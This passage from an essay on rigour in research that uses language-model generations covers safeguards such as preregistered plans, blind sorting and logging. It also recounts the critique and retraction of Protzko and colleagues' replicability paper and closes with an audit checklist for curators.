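| The plan | Nothing fixes the cut-off, so 14 of 60 can pass as "often" | The model sometimes blamed loyalty in an exploratory session |
| The money and neutral openings | The only count is 49 of 60 | The model mostly blamed loyalty after an opening that blamed loyalty |
| The record | Nobody can rule out rerolls or an earlier run that went badly | The researcher reports a count of 14 of 60 that nobody can check |
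| The colleague who sorts | The count is 19, one above the cut-off | By the researcher's own reading, 19 of 60 blamed loyalty |
| The outside reader | Nobody questions whether small groups are slow | The counts stand, but no outsider has criticised the idea |

Leaving out the other openings or the colleague changes the number. If the plan or the record is missing, the number is still 14, but readers lose their reason to trust it, and this problem is harder to spot in a finished post. A researcher who used none of the five safeguards can still say "I thought of this while writing with a language model", which is a respectable way to present an idea.

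### A package of practices and a retraction

In 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* on a package of practices meant to make findings more reliable: confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. Four laboratories each proposed four new findings from their own pilot work and ran a confirmatory test of each. All four laboratories then repeated every study. Of the 64 repeats, 55 (86%) showed a significant effect in the predicted direction, compared with about half in earlier projects. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* called this a "kitchen sink" approach that tested whether high replicability was possible in principle. The centre's executive director, Brian Nosek, was one of Protzko's co-authors.

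The paper also credited the practices for the high rate. In a critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that an observational design can't support that causal claim. The project had no comparison group of laboratories working without the package. The high rate might have come from the practices, or from the laboratories choosing robust effects because they knew others would try to replicate them.

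A bigger problem was that the paper departed from the project's original plan. According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer's published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the original study was about a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon could weaken it. The project found no support for this idea, and most of those results went into the supplement. The paper focused on replicability instead, using analyses that it described as preregistered although they were not.

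Outsiders could establish this because the files were public. In *Of course it's preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica Hullman (2023) went through them and found plans from 2018 and 2019, neither of which seemed to describe the main analysis. The notebooks containing the main results appeared about a year after the second plan.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months in which Hullman served as a reviewer. Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the reasons in the notice, which include misstated hypotheses, no preregistration for the analyses behind the title's claim, outcome measures chosen with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. Hullman also found only a handful of the preregistrations that the paper claimed for its pilot studies. The missing preregistrations matter because the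 paper's claim about the package covered the whole process, including how the laboratories found the effects.

Hullman says the authors attribute the retraction to a mistaken statement that they had preregistered a couple of analyses, and considers that explanation far too generous. One commenter on the post argues that the same faults are common in published research and that the journal held this paper to a higher standard. That may be true, but a higher standard is reasonable for a paper that recommends preregistration.

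The retraction leaves the question of whether the practices work about as open as before, and doesn't show that they fail. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, reports that 151 of 274 claims from older papers replicated, or 55%. Comparing that with the 86% would repeat the original mistake, because the two projects tested different kinds of effects and the laboratories in one of them chose which effects to test.

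A proper test of the five safeguards would randomly assign curators to combinations of them and fix the outcome measure beforehand. Each safeguard can be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations. With 160 curators, five per combination, researchers could estimate each safeguard's average effect by comparing the 80 curators who used it with the 80 who didn't. Testing whether opposing prompts help only when someone else chooses the continuations would take about four times as many curators to detect an effect of the same size. A cheaper first trial could compare the full set with no safeguards, and then drop one safeguard at a time.

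### How much to do for each use

Private brainstorming needs few safeguards. The curator leaves automatic saving on, because nobody can reconstruct the tree of continuations later, and labels the notes as exploratory. They can reroll and reword as much as they like, as long as they don't count the model's agreement as a reason to believe the idea.

For a public post that quotes generated text, readers need the exact prompt, the model and settings, the number of passages generated and kept, and a mark on every hand edit. It is also worth including two randomly chosen rejected passages beside each important quotation. This might take an hour if the session was saved. If the post implies that a passage is typical of the model, the curator should also generate 40 fresh continuations from the same point and report the count.

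A research claim that depends on generated text needs all five safeguards, at least two people besides the curator, and a plan in a public registry. In the invented session, meeting these requirements took eight hours in addition to the exploration.

### Questions for an auditor

Few people check whether a plan was followed unless they are assigned to. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* reports that all 100 preregistered meta-analyses in its sample deviated from their plans, with a median of nine deviations each and a median of eight undisclosed. *Comparing dream to reality* reports that 14 early preregistered psychology studies included unplanned analyses, and that only three of those studies disclosed all of them. *RegCheck* (2026) cites Syed's *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations* as evidence that very few editors and reviewers engage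 with the plan during review, and suggests that the work involved deters them. *RegCheck* is a tool that uses a language model to do part of the comparison between plan and paper.

The curator should therefore ask one named person to audit the session, and hand over everything in a single folder.

| Question | Document that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the reported claim match the outcome named in the plan? | The plan and the final text |
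| Did the curator date the plan before generating the first counted passage? | Registry entry and generation log |
| Do the prompts, settings and number of passages match the plan exactly? | The plan and the log |
| How many sessions did the curator start, and what became of each? | Numbered list of plans, and the model provider's bill |
| Who sorted the passages, and what did they know? | The brief, their saved choices, and their guess at the hoped-for result |
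| What changed after the curator opened the key? | A list of deviations with reasons |
| Whom did the curator ask to read the idea, and what did each person reply? | List of readers named beforehand, and every reply |

Willroth and Atherton (2024) provide a template for the list of deviations, based partly on a survey of 34 psychology journal editors. The Transparency Checklist, which *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* recommends, is a quick way to compare a preregistration and its paper with current standards.

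The auditor should start with the top row, because it takes five minutes and would have been enough to raise suspicion in the case of Protzko and colleagues. The question about abandoned sessions is the hardest to settle. A curator who runs a base model on their own computer gets no bill, so an unreported run leaves no outside record. Having someone else run the planned session and keep the log would help, though it can't rule out earlier private trials.

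If a document is missing, the auditor should treat the question as unanswered, however good the explanation sounds. The curator can still publish, but must use the weaker wording for any safeguard they can't document.
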